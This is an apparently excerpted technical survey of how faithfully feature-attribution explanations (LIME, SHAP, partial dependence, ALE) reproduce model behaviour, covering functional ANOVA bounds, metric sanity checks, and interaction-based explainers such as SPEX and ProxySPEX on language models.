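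Velmurugan and colleagues also found no clear winner between LIME and SHAP in 2021, because fidelity depended on the predictive model, the explanation method and the complexity of the data. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) tested LIME, Kernel SHAP and single-feature ablation on 32 datasets. It separated the records that all the models classified correctly from those that they all got wrong, and found that explanation quality did not always follow model accuracy. The dataset's complexity and the distribution of its features seemed to matter more.

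*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) shows that the dataset has a large effect. It tests explanations over a set of different models that fit the same data about equally well. The score is the rank correlation between the features' importance in the explanation and their effect on the model, for which random importance scores give 0. On California house prices, SHAP scores 0.626 and LIME 0.711. On a wine quality dataset with 11 correlated chemical measurements, they score 0.290 and 0.313. The score differs by 0.3 to 0.4 between the datasets but by less than 0.1 between the methods.

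Sometimes the score hardly changes with the number of features ablated. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) reports fidelity at several levels of ablation, from 3 features to 82. LIME's score for a neural network falls from 0.984 to 0.734 over that range. But for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, SHAP and LIME both score about 0.62 at every level, so the test gives no reason to prefer either method's ranking. The wine and housing figures are correlations between rankings, so LIME's 0.711 does not mean that its explanations reproduce 71% of the model's behavior.

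## How much of a model a sum of single-feature effects can recover

An additive explanation can have low fidelity because its numbers are poorly chosen, or because no sum of separate contributions can express part of what the model does. For "never fails", with the four phrases weighted equally, no additive formula has an R² above 1/3, so an additive explanation that reaches 1/3 is as good as possible. To judge a fidelity score on a real model, we need to know the highest score an additive formula could reach across thousands of records and dozens of columns.

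### The functional ANOVA and the additive share

The functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance) splits a model's output into a constant, a term for each feature, a term for each pair of features, and so on up to a term that involves all $p$ of them:

$$f(x) = f_0 + \sum_{j} f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k) + \dots + f_{1\dots p}(x).$$

Many papers call this the Hoeffding decomposition, after a 1948 paper by Wassily Hoeffding. The constant $f_0$ is the model's average output. The term $f_j$ is the main effect of feature $j$, and $f_{jk}$ is the interaction of features $j$ and $k$, which is what their joint effect adds to their two main effects.

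The equation alone does not determine the terms uniquely, because one can add something to $f_1$ and subtract it from $f_{12}$. For independent features, *SAILS* (2026) gives the usual extra rule that every term must average to zero over each of its own features. The terms are then uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the output.

The additive share is the fraction of a model's output variance that the best additive explanation could reproduce. For independent features it is

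$$\frac{\sum_j \operatorname{Var}(f_j)}{\operatorname{Var}(f)} .$$

In the two-word model, with all four phrases equally common, the main effect of "never" is +0.5 when the word is present and −0.5 when it is absent, so its variance is 0.25. "Fails" has the same main effect. The interaction is +1 when both words or neither word is present and −1 when only one is, so its variance is 1. The two main effects account for 0.5 of the total variance of 1.5, so the additive share is again 1/3.

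A product in a model's formula is not necessarily an interaction in this sense. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, each with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. Writing each feature as $x_j = \mu + z_j$ gives

$$x_1 x_2 = \mu^2 + \mu z_1 + \mu z_2 + z_1 z_2 ,$$

so the main effects have a total variance of $2\mu^2$ and the interaction has a variance of 1. The additive share is 0 if $\mu = 0$, two thirds if $\mu = 1$, and 98% if $\mu = 5$. The formula is the same in all three cases, so the additive share is a property of the model and the data together.

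In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (2018), an early version of the paper on distilled curves, Tan, Caruana and colleagues trained a network on a test function that shows both cases. Its features were independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. The term $x_1x_2$ left the distilled curve for $x_2$ unchanged, because $x_1$ averages zero. The term $|x_3|^{2|x_4|}$ averages $1/(2|x_4|+1)$ over $x_3$, so it added a peak at zero to the curve for $x_4$.

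### Independent features

Partial dependence is the model's average output when column $j$ of every record is set to $v$. If the features are independent, the other columns have the same distribution in records that already contain $v$ as in the full data. The average is therefore $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_j = v]$, and subtracting $f_0$ leaves the main effect $f_j$. Selbæk and Hammer use this to prove that the summed curves, $g = f_0 + \sum_j f_j$, are the best additive approximation to the model.

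The proof looks at the remainder $r = f - g$. Fix the value of one feature $j$ and average $r$ over all the others. The average of $f$ is $f_0 + f_j(x_j)$. The average of $g$ is the same, because each of the other curves averages to zero when its feature is independent of feature $j$. So $\mathbb{E}[r \mid X_j] = 0$ for every $j$, which makes the remainder uncorrelated with any function of one feature and with any sum of such functions. For any other additive function $a$, the cross term therefore vanishes:

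$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f-a)^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[r^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[(g-a)^2\bigr] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[r^2\bigr].$$

When the features are independent, whatever the summed curves miss is interaction, which no other additive method can recover. Giving each curve its own weight doesn't help, because the reweighted sum is still additive.

### What correlation changes

The proof uses independence in two steps, and both steps fail when the features are correlated. For example, suppose $f = x_1x_2$, where both features are standard normal (mean 0, variance 1) with correlation $\rho$. The partial dependence at $x_1 = 2$ is the average output after setting $x_1$ to 2 in every record. This is twice the average of $x_2$, which is 0. The partial dependence is also 0 at every other value of either feature, so both curves are flat whatever $\rho$ is, and their sum has an R² of 0.

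This is the right answer when $\rho = 0$, because $x_1x_2$ is then entirely interaction and no additive explanation captures any of it, but it is badly wrong when $\rho = 0.6$. A record with $x_1 = 2$ then tends to have $x_2$ near 1.2, and a record with $x_1 = -2$ tends to have $x_2$ near −1.2, so the product is around 2.4 in both cases. The first feature alone is then highly informative about the output, whose average among records with a given $x_1$ is $\rho x_1^2$.

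The best additive function must still leave a remainder that averages to zero at each value of each feature. By symmetry, try the curve $k(x_j^2 - 1)$ for both features. Among records with a given $x_1$, the average of $x_2^2 - 1$ is $\rho^2(x_1^2 - 1)$, so the requirement becomes

$$\rho\,(x_1^2 - 1) = k\,(x_1^2-1) + k\rho^2\,(x_1^2-1), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad k = \frac{\rho}{1+\rho^2}.$$

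The variance of the two curves together is $4\rho^2/(1+\rho^2)$, and the variance of $x_1x_2$ is $1+\rho^2$. The additive share is therefore

$$\frac{4\rho^2}{(1+\rho^2)^2},$$

or about 30% at $\rho = 0.3$ and 78% at $\rho = 0.6$. It reaches 100% at $\rho = 1$, where the two features are identical and the product is just $x_1^2$.

The failure occurs only when features are correlated and the model includes interactions. If a model is additive, its partial dependence curves reproduce it exactly, however correlated the features are, because the terms for the other features average to the same constant at every value of $v$.

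Statisticians have extended the functional ANOVA to dependent features. *L2 Boosting on generalized Hoeffding decomposition for dependent variables* (2013) uses a version that is unique if its terms satisfy an orthogonality rule and the joint distribution meets mild conditions. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (2023) generalises the decomposition under two conditions, one of which rules out perfect functional dependence among the inputs. But these decompositions depend on the joint distribution of the features, which an analyst with 50 columns and a thousand records can estimate only roughly.

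### Shapley values and generalized additive models

A generalized additive model, or GAM, is a constant plus one curve per feature, fitted directly to data. People can read such a model by looking at its curves. Two papers from 2022 show exactly how SHAP values relate to it. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, decompose the model into terms $m_S$ using the marginal meaning of an absent feature, so that each partial dependence curve is a main effect plus a constant. The SHAP value of feature $j$ is then

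$$\phi_j(x) = m_j(x_j) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k} m_{jk}(x_j,x_k) + \dots + \frac{1}{p}\, m_{1\dots p}(x) .$$

Shapley values split each interaction evenly among the features that take part in it. In "never fails", measured from the empty phrase, "never" alone contributes −1, "fails" alone contributes −1, and their interaction adds +4, so each word gets $-1 + 4/2 = +1$. The interaction was ±1 in the variance calculation because that calculation measures from the average over all four phrases.

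If a model has no interactions, only the first term remains and SHAP returns the model's own curves. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove that this holds for the marginal version of SHAP even when the features depend on each other, while the conditional version requires independent features. They also trained a GAM on US census data about travel to work and ran the standard Kernel SHAP software on it. For the feature they plotted, the SHAP values lay almost exactly on the GAM's curve, including its sudden steps.

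When a model contains interactions, a single SHAP value combines main effects and interaction effects that a reader cannot separate. Hiabu and colleagues use the model $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$, with standardized features whose correlation is 0.3. For a record with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -0.7$, the main effect of $x_1$ is +0.4 and its half of the interaction is −0.4, so its SHAP value is 0 even though the model uses $x_1$. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that quite different functions can produce the same Shapley values. For the same reason, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) warns that a plot of SHAP values against age shows how the prediction changes with age only if the model is additive.

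Averaging SHAP values into curves has an unexpected advantage when features are correlated, because the curves for $x_1x_2$ are no longer flat. Each feature's SHAP value is $(x_1x_2 - \rho)/2$, and averaging it over records with the same $x_1$ gives $\tfrac{\rho}{2}(x_1^2-1)$. ALE gives the same curve. The model's slope in $x_1$ is $x_2$, which averages $\rho x_1$ among records with nearby values of $x_1$, and adding up those slopes gives $\tfrac{\rho}{2}x_1^2$ plus a constant.

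| Source of the curves, $\rho = 0.6$ | Curve for $x_1$ | R² of the summed curves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partial dependence | 0 | 0 |
| ALE | $0.30\,(x_1^2-1)$ | 0.70 |
| SHAP values averaged at each $x_1$ | $0.30\,(x_1^2-1)$ | 0.70 |
| Best additive function | $0.44\,(x_1^2-1)$ | 0.78 |

In general, the averaged SHAP curve equals the partial dependence curve plus the feature's share of the part of the interactions that its own value predicts. When the features are independent, this added term is zero and the two curves are identical.

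### How additive trained models are

Real models are much closer to additive than $x_1x_2$, and many are nearly additive. *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2019) defines a model's interaction strength as 1 minus the R² of its summed ALE curves. For random forests it was 0.06 on bike rentals, 0.10 on Boston house prices, 0.25 on superconductors and 0.30 on abalone (a shellfish dataset). On the abalone data, a support vector machine matched the forest's accuracy with an interaction strength of only 0.12.

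Tasters score white wine quality from 0 to 10. The most accurate model tested for predicting these scores was a set of boosted trees, with an average error of 0.41 points and an interaction strength of 0.64. Limiting the interaction strength to 0.2 raised the error to 0.52. The table above shows that ALE curves are not always the best additive summary, so these interaction strengths probably overstate how much an additive explanation has to miss.

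Selbæk and Hammer compared the four explanation methods on 13 real tables (270 to 8,192 rows) and 9 synthetic designs. On each, they trained a random forest, gradient-boosted trees, a small neural network and a support vector machine, and repeated this over 20 random splits. They computed each explanation on three quarters of the records, turned it into one curve per column, and added up the curves to predict the model's outputs on the remaining quarter.

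The step from SHAP values to curves is necessary because a record's SHAP values always add up to the model's output for that record. On bike-rental data, Tan and colleagues found that individual SHAP values predicted the real outcomes with an error of 0.37, about the same as the network's 0.38, while the averaged SHAP curves had an error of 1.02. Selbæk and Hammer warn against predicting a new record by interpolating between the summed SHAP values of its neighbours. Such a prediction depends only on the sums, so invented scores with the same sums would predict equally well.

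The table below shows the average R² on the 13 real datasets. In the middle column, each curve has its own weight, fitted to the model's outputs by least squares. In the last column, each curve's values are shuffled along its axis, which keeps the sizes of the effects but attaches them to the wrong feature values.

| Method | Nothing refitted | One weight per curve refitted | Curves shuffled, nothing refitted |
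| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 | −0.416 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 | −0.741 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 | −0.654 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 | −0.218 |

Without refitting, SHAP leads partial dependence by 0.096 and does better on 12 of the 13 datasets. ALE and partial dependence are too close to separate. LIME's curves have roughly the right shapes but are too small because its regression shrinks the slopes toward zero. Refitting corrects much of that. It also reduces SHAP's lead over partial dependence to 0.018, so most of the lead comes from the size of the curves rather than their shape.

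The order reversed on the five synthetic designs with independent features. SHAP was worse than partial dependence on each, by 0.005 on average. The theory predicts this because the two methods estimate the same curve when features are independent, and SHAP's estimate is noisier.

To check whether averaging explained SHAP's result, Selbæk and Hammer applied the same averaging to the model's raw outputs. After refitting, those curves reached an average R² of 0.781, lower than SHAP, ALE and partial dependence. They conclude that SHAP's advantage lies in its scores. The control shows that averaging alone is not enough, but averaging could still contribute to the advantage. In the $x_1x_2$ example, the SHAP curve beats the flat partial dependence curve only because the average runs over correlated records.

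Correlation between features also makes the sum of partial dependence curves an unreliable upper limit. On the real data, 48% of the individual results for the other methods had a higher R² than that sum. The additive share is still a true upper limit for these predictors, but with correlated features one has to estimate it by fitting an additive model to the black box's outputs. When Tan and colleagues did this for neural networks on five datasets, the fitted curves matched the network more closely than partial dependence or SHAP curves on all five. On a loan dataset, the typical error was 1.71 for the best fitted curves, 3.85 for partial dependence and 4.83 for SHAP, so SHAP's lead over partial dependence is not a general rule.

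### Trees and smooth models under strong correlation

In three of the synthetic designs, Selbæk and Hammer kept the mixture of additive and interaction terms fixed and varied only the correlation between the eight features. At a correlation of 0.85, the summed partial dependence curves still reproduced the two tree-based models well, but not the two smooth ones.

| Model at correlation 0.85 | R², nothing refitted | Gain from refitting |
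| --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest | 0.905 | 0.035 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.885 | 0.062 |
| Support vector machine | 0.623 | 0.175 |
| Neural network | 0.541 | 0.272 |

They attribute this to partial dependence querying the model on combinations of values that almost never occur. A tree can only return values it learned from real records, even for an impossible input, while a neural network or a support vector machine extrapolates and may return something much too large or too small. That would distort the height of the curves, which one weight per curve can correct. They did not test this explanation directly, but one could by comparing the models' outputs on realistic and unrealistic combinations.

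Refitting cannot help when features are independent, so the gain from refitting has been proposed as a test for dependence that takes little computation. With independent features, the gain was within 0.4% of zero for three of the four models and slightly negative for random forests. With correlated features, it was positive for all four and kept rising with the correlation for every model except the random forest, where it levelled off at about 4%. But a gain of zero doesn't prove that the features are independent. The partial dependence curves of $x_1x_2$ are flat at any correlation and stay flat when multiplied by a weight, so refitting gains nothing even when the features are correlated.

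Selbæk and Hammer estimate that not refitting lowers R² by 1% to 2% at the correlations typical of real tables. That estimate comes from the synthetic design with a correlation of 0.3. On their real datasets, refitting raised the R² of partial dependence from 0.702 to 0.805, a gain of about 15%, so either real tables contain stronger dependence than the synthetic design or something else also distorts the curves.

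The averages also leave out the worst case, a dataset of telescope observations, because the partial dependence curves for one support vector machine were so inaccurate that this single result would have dominated every average. This is probably the dataset Tan and colleagues call Magic, where partial dependence had an error of 3.17, compared with 2.15 for SHAP and 1.75 for the best fitted curves. Partial dependence can therefore do much worse than an average of 0.702 suggests.

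The results also cover only a narrow kind of data. All the tables are small, and the selection favours continuous columns because a curve over a yes-or-no column has only two points. Every SHAP and LIME curve used 20 bins, and nobody has checked whether using 10 or 50 would change the ranking. The paper's total of 2,000 evaluations implies 25 datasets, but its lists of 13 and 9 add up to 22, though the count for the real data is consistent.

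Classification results also depend on whether one explains probabilities or log-odds. A logistic regression is additive in log-odds but not in probability. Selbæk and Hammer chose probabilities because tree ensembles often output exactly 0 or 1, where the log-odds are infinite and a program has to cut them off at some finite value. On one dataset, 60% of the predictions were at these extremes, and the cut-off alone pushed the R² of the summed partial dependence curves down to −2.11.

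### Metrics that prefer damaged explanations

Shuffling and adding noise also test the metrics. A damaged explanation is worse than the intact one by construction, so a fidelity metric should score it lower. Selbæk and Hammer damaged every explanation in four ways, by adding one of three levels of noise to the curves or by shuffling them, and counted how often six metrics ranked the intact version higher, which guessing would do half the time.

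| Metric | Correct, all four kinds of damage | Correct, shuffled curves only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faithfulness correlation | 98.0% | 99.8% |
| R² of the summed curves | 96.7% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | 95.8% | 95.6% |
| Infidelity | 73.8% | 34.7% |
| Sparseness | 34.6% | 29.1% |
| Complexity | 32.4% | 28.3% |

Faithfulness correlation, which compares drops in output with the summed scores of the removed features, and the R² of the summed curves are too close to tell apart. Sparseness and complexity both reward explanations that concentrate their scores on a few features. Random noise tends to enlarge some scores at the expense of others, so an explanation damaged by noise often looks more concentrated. Neither sparseness nor complexity was designed to measure fidelity, but benchmarks often list them beside metrics that were, so readers could easily mistake a better score for a better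 explanation.

Infidelity usually ranked the shuffled curves above the intact ones. Selbæk and Hammer attribute this to the metric's sensitivity to the size of the scores, which shuffling preserves. Their use of small random changes to the input may also have contributed. Yeh and colleagues proved that, for very small changes to one feature, the best scores are gradients rather than contributions measured from an average.

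The good result for max-sensitivity also needs some caution, because this stability measure from Yeh and colleagues penalises the jagged curves that noise and shuffling produce, but not a smooth curve that is wrong.

### Predicting the real outcome

Selbæk and Hammer also used the summed curves to predict the real outcomes instead of the model's outputs. They evaluated these predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

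| Predictor | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Black-box models, average of the four | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted directly to the data | 0.900 |
| SHAP curves | 0.895 |
| Partial dependence curves | 0.890 |
| Linear model fitted directly to the data | 0.883 |
| ALE curves | 0.870 |
| LIME curves | 0.845 |

They read this as support for combining an accurate black box with explanations, because the black box keeps its extra accuracy and the explanations carry nearly as much information about the task as an interpretable model would. The same numbers also support using an interpretable model from the start, because the additive model predicts slightly better than the SHAP curves and its own curves describe it exactly.

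The additive model's AUC differs from that of the black boxes by only 0.017, although the SHAP curves miss about a fifth of the variance in the models' outputs. The two figures are not directly comparable, because AUC depends only on the order of the predictions and applies only to the classification datasets. Still, much of the interaction in these models appears to add little to their accuracy. Bordt and von Luxburg found a clearer case in nearest-neighbour classifiers, which predict a record's class from the most similar training records. These classifiers contained far more interaction than a GAM without interactions, yet tended to be less accurate.

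## What adding combinations of features recovers, and what it costs

An explanation can also score combinations of features. For "never fails", one extra term is enough:

$$\text{score} = 0 - 1\cdot\text{never} - 1\cdot\text{fails} + 4\cdot\text{never}\cdot\text{fails},$$

where each word stands for 1 if it is present and 0 if it is deleted. The last term counts only when both words are there. This formula gives all four of the sentiment model's scores exactly, so R² rises from the additive limit of 1/3 to 1.

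A formula with enough terms can always reproduce the model's outputs exactly on the masked copies of one input. With $n$ features that are each kept or removed, there are $2^n$ masks and $2^n$ subsets of features, so the formula can have one term per mask. The term for the empty subset is a constant, equal to the model's output on the empty input. The single-feature terms then make the formula match the model on masks that keep one feature, the pair terms on masks that keep two, and so on up to the full input. But each extra feature doubles the number of terms and queries. Whether combinations help in practice depends on how many terms are needed to reproduce the model's outputs, and on whether a person can read that many.

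### Interaction indices

An interaction index of order $d$ scores every combination of up to $d$ features. Faith-Shap fits a formula with all terms up to order $d$ to the model's outputs by least squares, weighting the masks as Kernel SHAP does. At order 1 it returns ordinary Shapley values. Faith-Banzhaf fits the same formula but weights every mask equally. At order 1 it returns Banzhaf values, which average the change in output from adding a feature, counting every combination of the other features equally. For "never fails", both indices at order 2 return the four numbers in the formula above, because a formula for two words has no terms above order 2. Bordt and von Luxburg's n-Shapley values range from ordinary Shapley values at $n = 1$ to a complete decomposition of the model when $n$ is the number of features.

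The number of terms grows roughly as $n^d$, where $n$ is the number of features and $d$ is the highest order of combination included. Up to order 3, there are 1,351 terms for 20 features, 166,751 for 100 and about 167 million for 1,000. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) put the practical limit of existing interaction methods at around 20 features, the length of one long sentence if each word is a feature.

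### How SPEX finds the large terms

SPEX (Spectral Explainer) doesn't list the combinations. It assumes that only a few of them matter and designs the masks so that those few can be decoded from the model's outputs. For this it writes the outputs as a Fourier transform over masks:

$$f(m) = \sum_{k} (-1)^{\langle m, k\rangle} F(k) .$$

Here $m$ is a mask, $k$ marks the features that a term involves, and $\langle m, k\rangle$ is the number of those features that the mask keeps. A term contributes $+F(k)$ if that number is even and $-F(k)$ if it is odd. For "never fails", the coefficients are 0 for the constant, −1/2 for each single word, and 1 for the pair. With both words present, the single-word terms contribute +1/2 each and the pair contributes +1, for a total of +2.

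The pair's coefficient was 4 in the formula that multiplies the words together, and both that formula and the Fourier version are exact. Kang and colleagues prefer the Fourier version because it is less sensitive to noise. The coefficient of a five-word product adds and subtracts 32 separate model outputs, so small errors in them can accumulate, whereas a Fourier coefficient is an average over all the masks. The squares of the Fourier coefficients add up to the variance of the output ($0.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.5$), so they directly give each term's share of R².

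The two words are enough to show how the decoding works. Suppose a program always keeps or deletes "never" and "fails" together. The model outputs +2 when both are kept and 0 when both are deleted. Half the sum of these outputs is 1, which equals the constant plus the pair's coefficient. Half the difference (empty minus full) is −1, which equals the sum of the two single-word coefficients. Next, the program reverses what it does to "never" in both masks, so that each mask keeps one word and deletes the other. Both outputs are now −1, so the half-sum is −1 and the half-difference is 0.

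The half-sum has kept its size but changed its sign, so it must contain one large term, and that term must involve "never". Reversing "fails" instead has the same effect, so the term also involves "fails", and the program has found the pair and its coefficient. The half-difference went from −1 to 0, which no single term could cause, so the program sets it aside as a mixture of terms.

SPEX does the same with hundreds of features, in three steps:

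1. It ties the features together at random. Eight on/off switches control all the features, and each feature is kept or removed according to whether an odd or even number of the switches assigned to it are on. The 256 settings of the switches give 256 masks, and a Fourier transform of the 256 outputs gives 256 sums of coefficients. If only about 100 coefficients are large, many of these sums contain exactly one of them. SPEX draws three such arrangements, so that large terms which fall into the same sum in one usually separate in another.
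2. It repeats the queries with chosen sets of features reversed. Every reversal shows whether the large term in a sum involves an odd number of the reversed features. Reversing one feature at a time would take 1,000 rounds for 1,000 features. SPEX takes its sets from a BCH code, a standard error-correcting code in digital communications, and needs only 55 rounds. In the basic version, decoding is guaranteed to work if the number of features in the term plus the number of wrong signs is at most 5.
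3. When it has decoded a term, it estimates the coefficient and subtracts the term from every sum that contains it. This often leaves another sum with only one large term, so the program tries again until it can decode nothing more.

This takes $3 \times 256 \times 56 = 43{,}008$ queries for a text of 1,000 words and 21,504 for 12 to 36 features. The queries don't depend on each other's results, so they can all run in parallel.

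### How much SPEX recovers

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews and on 100 examples each from two question-answering datasets, DROP and HotpotQA. DROP questions require counting, sorting and arithmetic over a passage, and HotpotQA questions need facts from several Wikipedia articles. For the reviews, the model was DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify sentiment. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered the questions, and the value to be explained was how strongly the masked text still led it to its original answer. The features were words in the reviews and in DROP, and sentences in HotpotQA. The researchers computed R² on 10,000 random test masks per example.

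| Input | Terms in SPEX | SPEX | Banzhaf | LIME | SHAP | Best other interaction index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 370 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 150 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.67 | −0.25 | 0.90 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.59 | −17.31 | not feasible |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 77 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.53 |
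| DROP, 256–511 words | 57 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.43 | −5.29 | not feasible |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 108 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.38 | −1.09 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 79 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.53 | −0.31 | not feasible |

The values in the Banzhaf column come from an additive formula fitted to equally weighted masks, so they also estimate the additive share on these inputs. They are lowest, at 0.29 and 0.38, on short examples from the two question-answering tasks, where one would expect combinations to matter most. SPEX also adds the most on those examples.

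Among the interaction methods, only SPEX can handle long inputs, but its advantage is smaller on them. For DROP passages of 256 to 511 words, it raises R² from 0.44 to 0.48, which leaves about half of the variance unexplained. Either the remaining variance comes from many small terms, or 35,000 queries were too few to find the large ones. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail when the model's outputs have no sparse structure.

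The perfect score on the shortest reviews means little, because a review of up to 14 words has at most 16,384 masks, fewer than the number of queries SPEX was allowed.

SHAP's very low scores partly reflect a mismatch with the test. Shapley values must match the model exactly on the full and the empty input, but a random test mask keeps about half the features. LIME, Banzhaf and SPEX have no such constraint, and Banzhaf and SPEX target the equally weighted masks that the test uses. Adding combinations doesn't remove the mismatch. On the short HotpotQA examples, second-order Faith-Shap had an R² of −19.14, far below SHAP's −1.09, and it reached 0.73 only at the fourth order. More terms are sure to help only if the method fits them to the kind of mask used in the test.

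One case study checks an explanation by editing the prompt. Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the five people and pulling the lever would merely strain an unstretched arm. They asked whether it is true that you should not pull the lever, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. SHAP scored "pulling" and "lever" as harmful and the words around them as helpful, whereas SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the final sentence, which is about stretching. Deleting that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, which is consistent with SPEX's negative scores. This is only one example, but a reader might want to know whether an explanation can predict the effect of an edit.

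### Fewer queries with ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of queries is a lot to explain one output of a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts the number by a factor of about ten by using a second regularity in the terms. When a group of features has a large interaction, its subsets tend to have large terms too. In "never fails", for example, the pair has a large term and so does each word.

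The researchers took the largest terms, dropped one feature at a time from each, and checked whether the remaining term was also among the largest. Suppose the four largest terms are the constant, feature 1, feature 2, and features 1 and 3 together. The first three each score 1. The pair scores 1/2 because feature 1 is on the list and feature 3 is not, so the average is 7/8. Across 20 examples from sentiment classification and image captioning, the average was always above 80%. But they measured it on functions that SPEX had already fitted with an R² above 0.9, so the evidence comes from inputs where SPEX does well.

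Decision trees suit this pattern because they build combinations one split at a time. ProxySPEX queries the model on random masks and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the outputs from the masks. It then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients without further queries and keeps the largest. Sometimes it also re-estimates those coefficients by regression on the original outputs.

Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with SPEX and with a sparse additive fit on four datasets, the three above plus captioned photographs. ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than the additive fit, whose R² stopped improving as queries increased. ProxySPEX reduced running time less than it reduced queries, because training the trees also takes time. It was about three times faster than SPEX with DistilBERT and about five times faster with CLIP, a larger image-and-text model.

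A tree can miss a combination of features that have no effect on their own. Suppose a model scores a phrase +1 if it contains both of two words or neither, and −1 if it contains just one. Splitting on either word would leave an average of 0 on both sides, so a program that looks for the best next split would find no gain from either and would not start. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that boosted trees do worse on functions with few terms and no hierarchy, meaning that a combination can have an effect even when its parts do not.

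They also found that about 200 coefficients were enough on the two tasks they examined, sentiment and captioning. This seems to mean that 200 coefficients matched the fidelity of the full set taken from the trees, not that they reproduced the language model.

### Whether 200 terms explain anything

An explanation that includes interactions can have fewer terms than an additive one. An additive explanation of a 1,500-word review has 1,500 scores, while SPEX used 82 terms on average for such reviews and had a higher R².

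A Fourier term is much harder to read than a score for a word, though. The term for five words changes sign whenever any one of them is deleted, and the effect of deleting a word depends on every term that includes it. Most people would rather read "this adds 4 when all of these words are present". Rewriting a single five-word Fourier term in that form can produce 32 terms, since

$$(-1)^{m_1+\dots+m_5} = (1-2m_1)(1-2m_2)\cdots(1-2m_5),$$

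and multiplying out the brackets gives one term for every subset of the five words. So 200 Fourier terms may become a far longer list once they are in a readable form, although terms for single words and pairs grow much less.

One can also convert the coefficients back into one score per feature. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = -2 \sum_{k \ni i,\; |k| \text{ odd}} \frac{F(k)}{|k|},$$

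where the sum runs over the terms that involve $i$ and an odd number of features in total. Pairs drop out altogether. For "never fails", each word gets $-2 \times (-1/2) = +1$ whether the pair's coefficient is 1, 0 or 100. This gives a familiar list, but throws away the very thing that SPEX used its extra queries to find.

Some evidence suggests that at least the largest terms make sense to people. Annotators marked the sentences needed to answer each HotpotQA question, and SPEX's ten most important interactions matched those sentences better than third-order Faith-Shap or Faith-Banzhaf did. In one example with 128 sentences, SPEX's top three-way interaction was exactly the three marked sentences. These comparisons test only whether the interactions are plausible, because the model might have used other sentences. Kang and colleagues did not test whether readers could predict the model's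 outputs from the terms. They and Butler and colleagues both list the difficulty of interpreting interactions as a limitation.

A program can use all 200 terms of the sparse formula. Butler and colleagues used them to work out which features to delete in order to change the output most, which would be impractical if they had to query the model on every subset. They also treated CIFAR-10 training images as the features and found groups of near-duplicates, which contributed less together than the sum of their separate effects. In both cases, the formula serves as a small, fast approximation of the model. A person who reads only the ten largest terms is using a different explanation with a lower R², and should be told that R².

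### Products of many features

You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, argue that one score per feature must fail as inputs get larger. Their tests resemble deletion and insertion but use every possible subset of the features instead of one ranked order. If an explanation gives feature $i$ the score $\alpha_i$, its deletion error on a subset $S$ is

$$\Bigl|\, f(x) - f(x_{\text{without } S}) - \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i \Bigr| ,$$

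the gap between the real drop in output and the drop the scores predict. The total deletion error adds this up over all $2^d$ subsets of $d$ features. The total insertion error does the same for the rise in output when the features in $S$ are added to an empty input.

A model that multiplies four binary features outputs 1 if all four are present and 0 otherwise. Deleting one or more features from the full set therefore lowers the output by 1. If every feature has a score of 1/2, the predicted drop is 1/2 for one deletion, 1 for two, 3/2 for three and 2 for all four. The errors are 1/2 on each of the four single deletions, 0 on the six pairs, 1/2 on each of the four triples and 1 on the full set. They total 5, the lowest total that any choice of scores can achieve.

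Here is what You and colleagues proved and what they conjectured:

| Claim | Status |
| --- | --- |
| A linear program gives a lower bound on the total deletion error for a product, and on the total insertion error for a sum of two overlapping products | Proved |
| One score per feature can hold the total insertion error for a single product to at most 1 | Proved |
| A formula with $m$ terms needs at most $m$ groups of features for zero error on both tests | Proved |
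| The lower bounds grow exponentially with the number of features | Conjectured from solutions for 2 to 20 features and a fitted curve |

For the single product, a short argument confirms the exponential growth. The total error is a convex function of the scores and treats all the features alike, so averaging over every reordering of the best scores can't make them worse, and equal scores are therefore as good as any. If $d$ is even, a score of $2/d$ for each feature is best, and the total is

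$$\binom{d}{d/2} - 1 ,$$

which is 5 for four features and 184,755 for twenty. The fitted curve gives about 185,000 for twenty.

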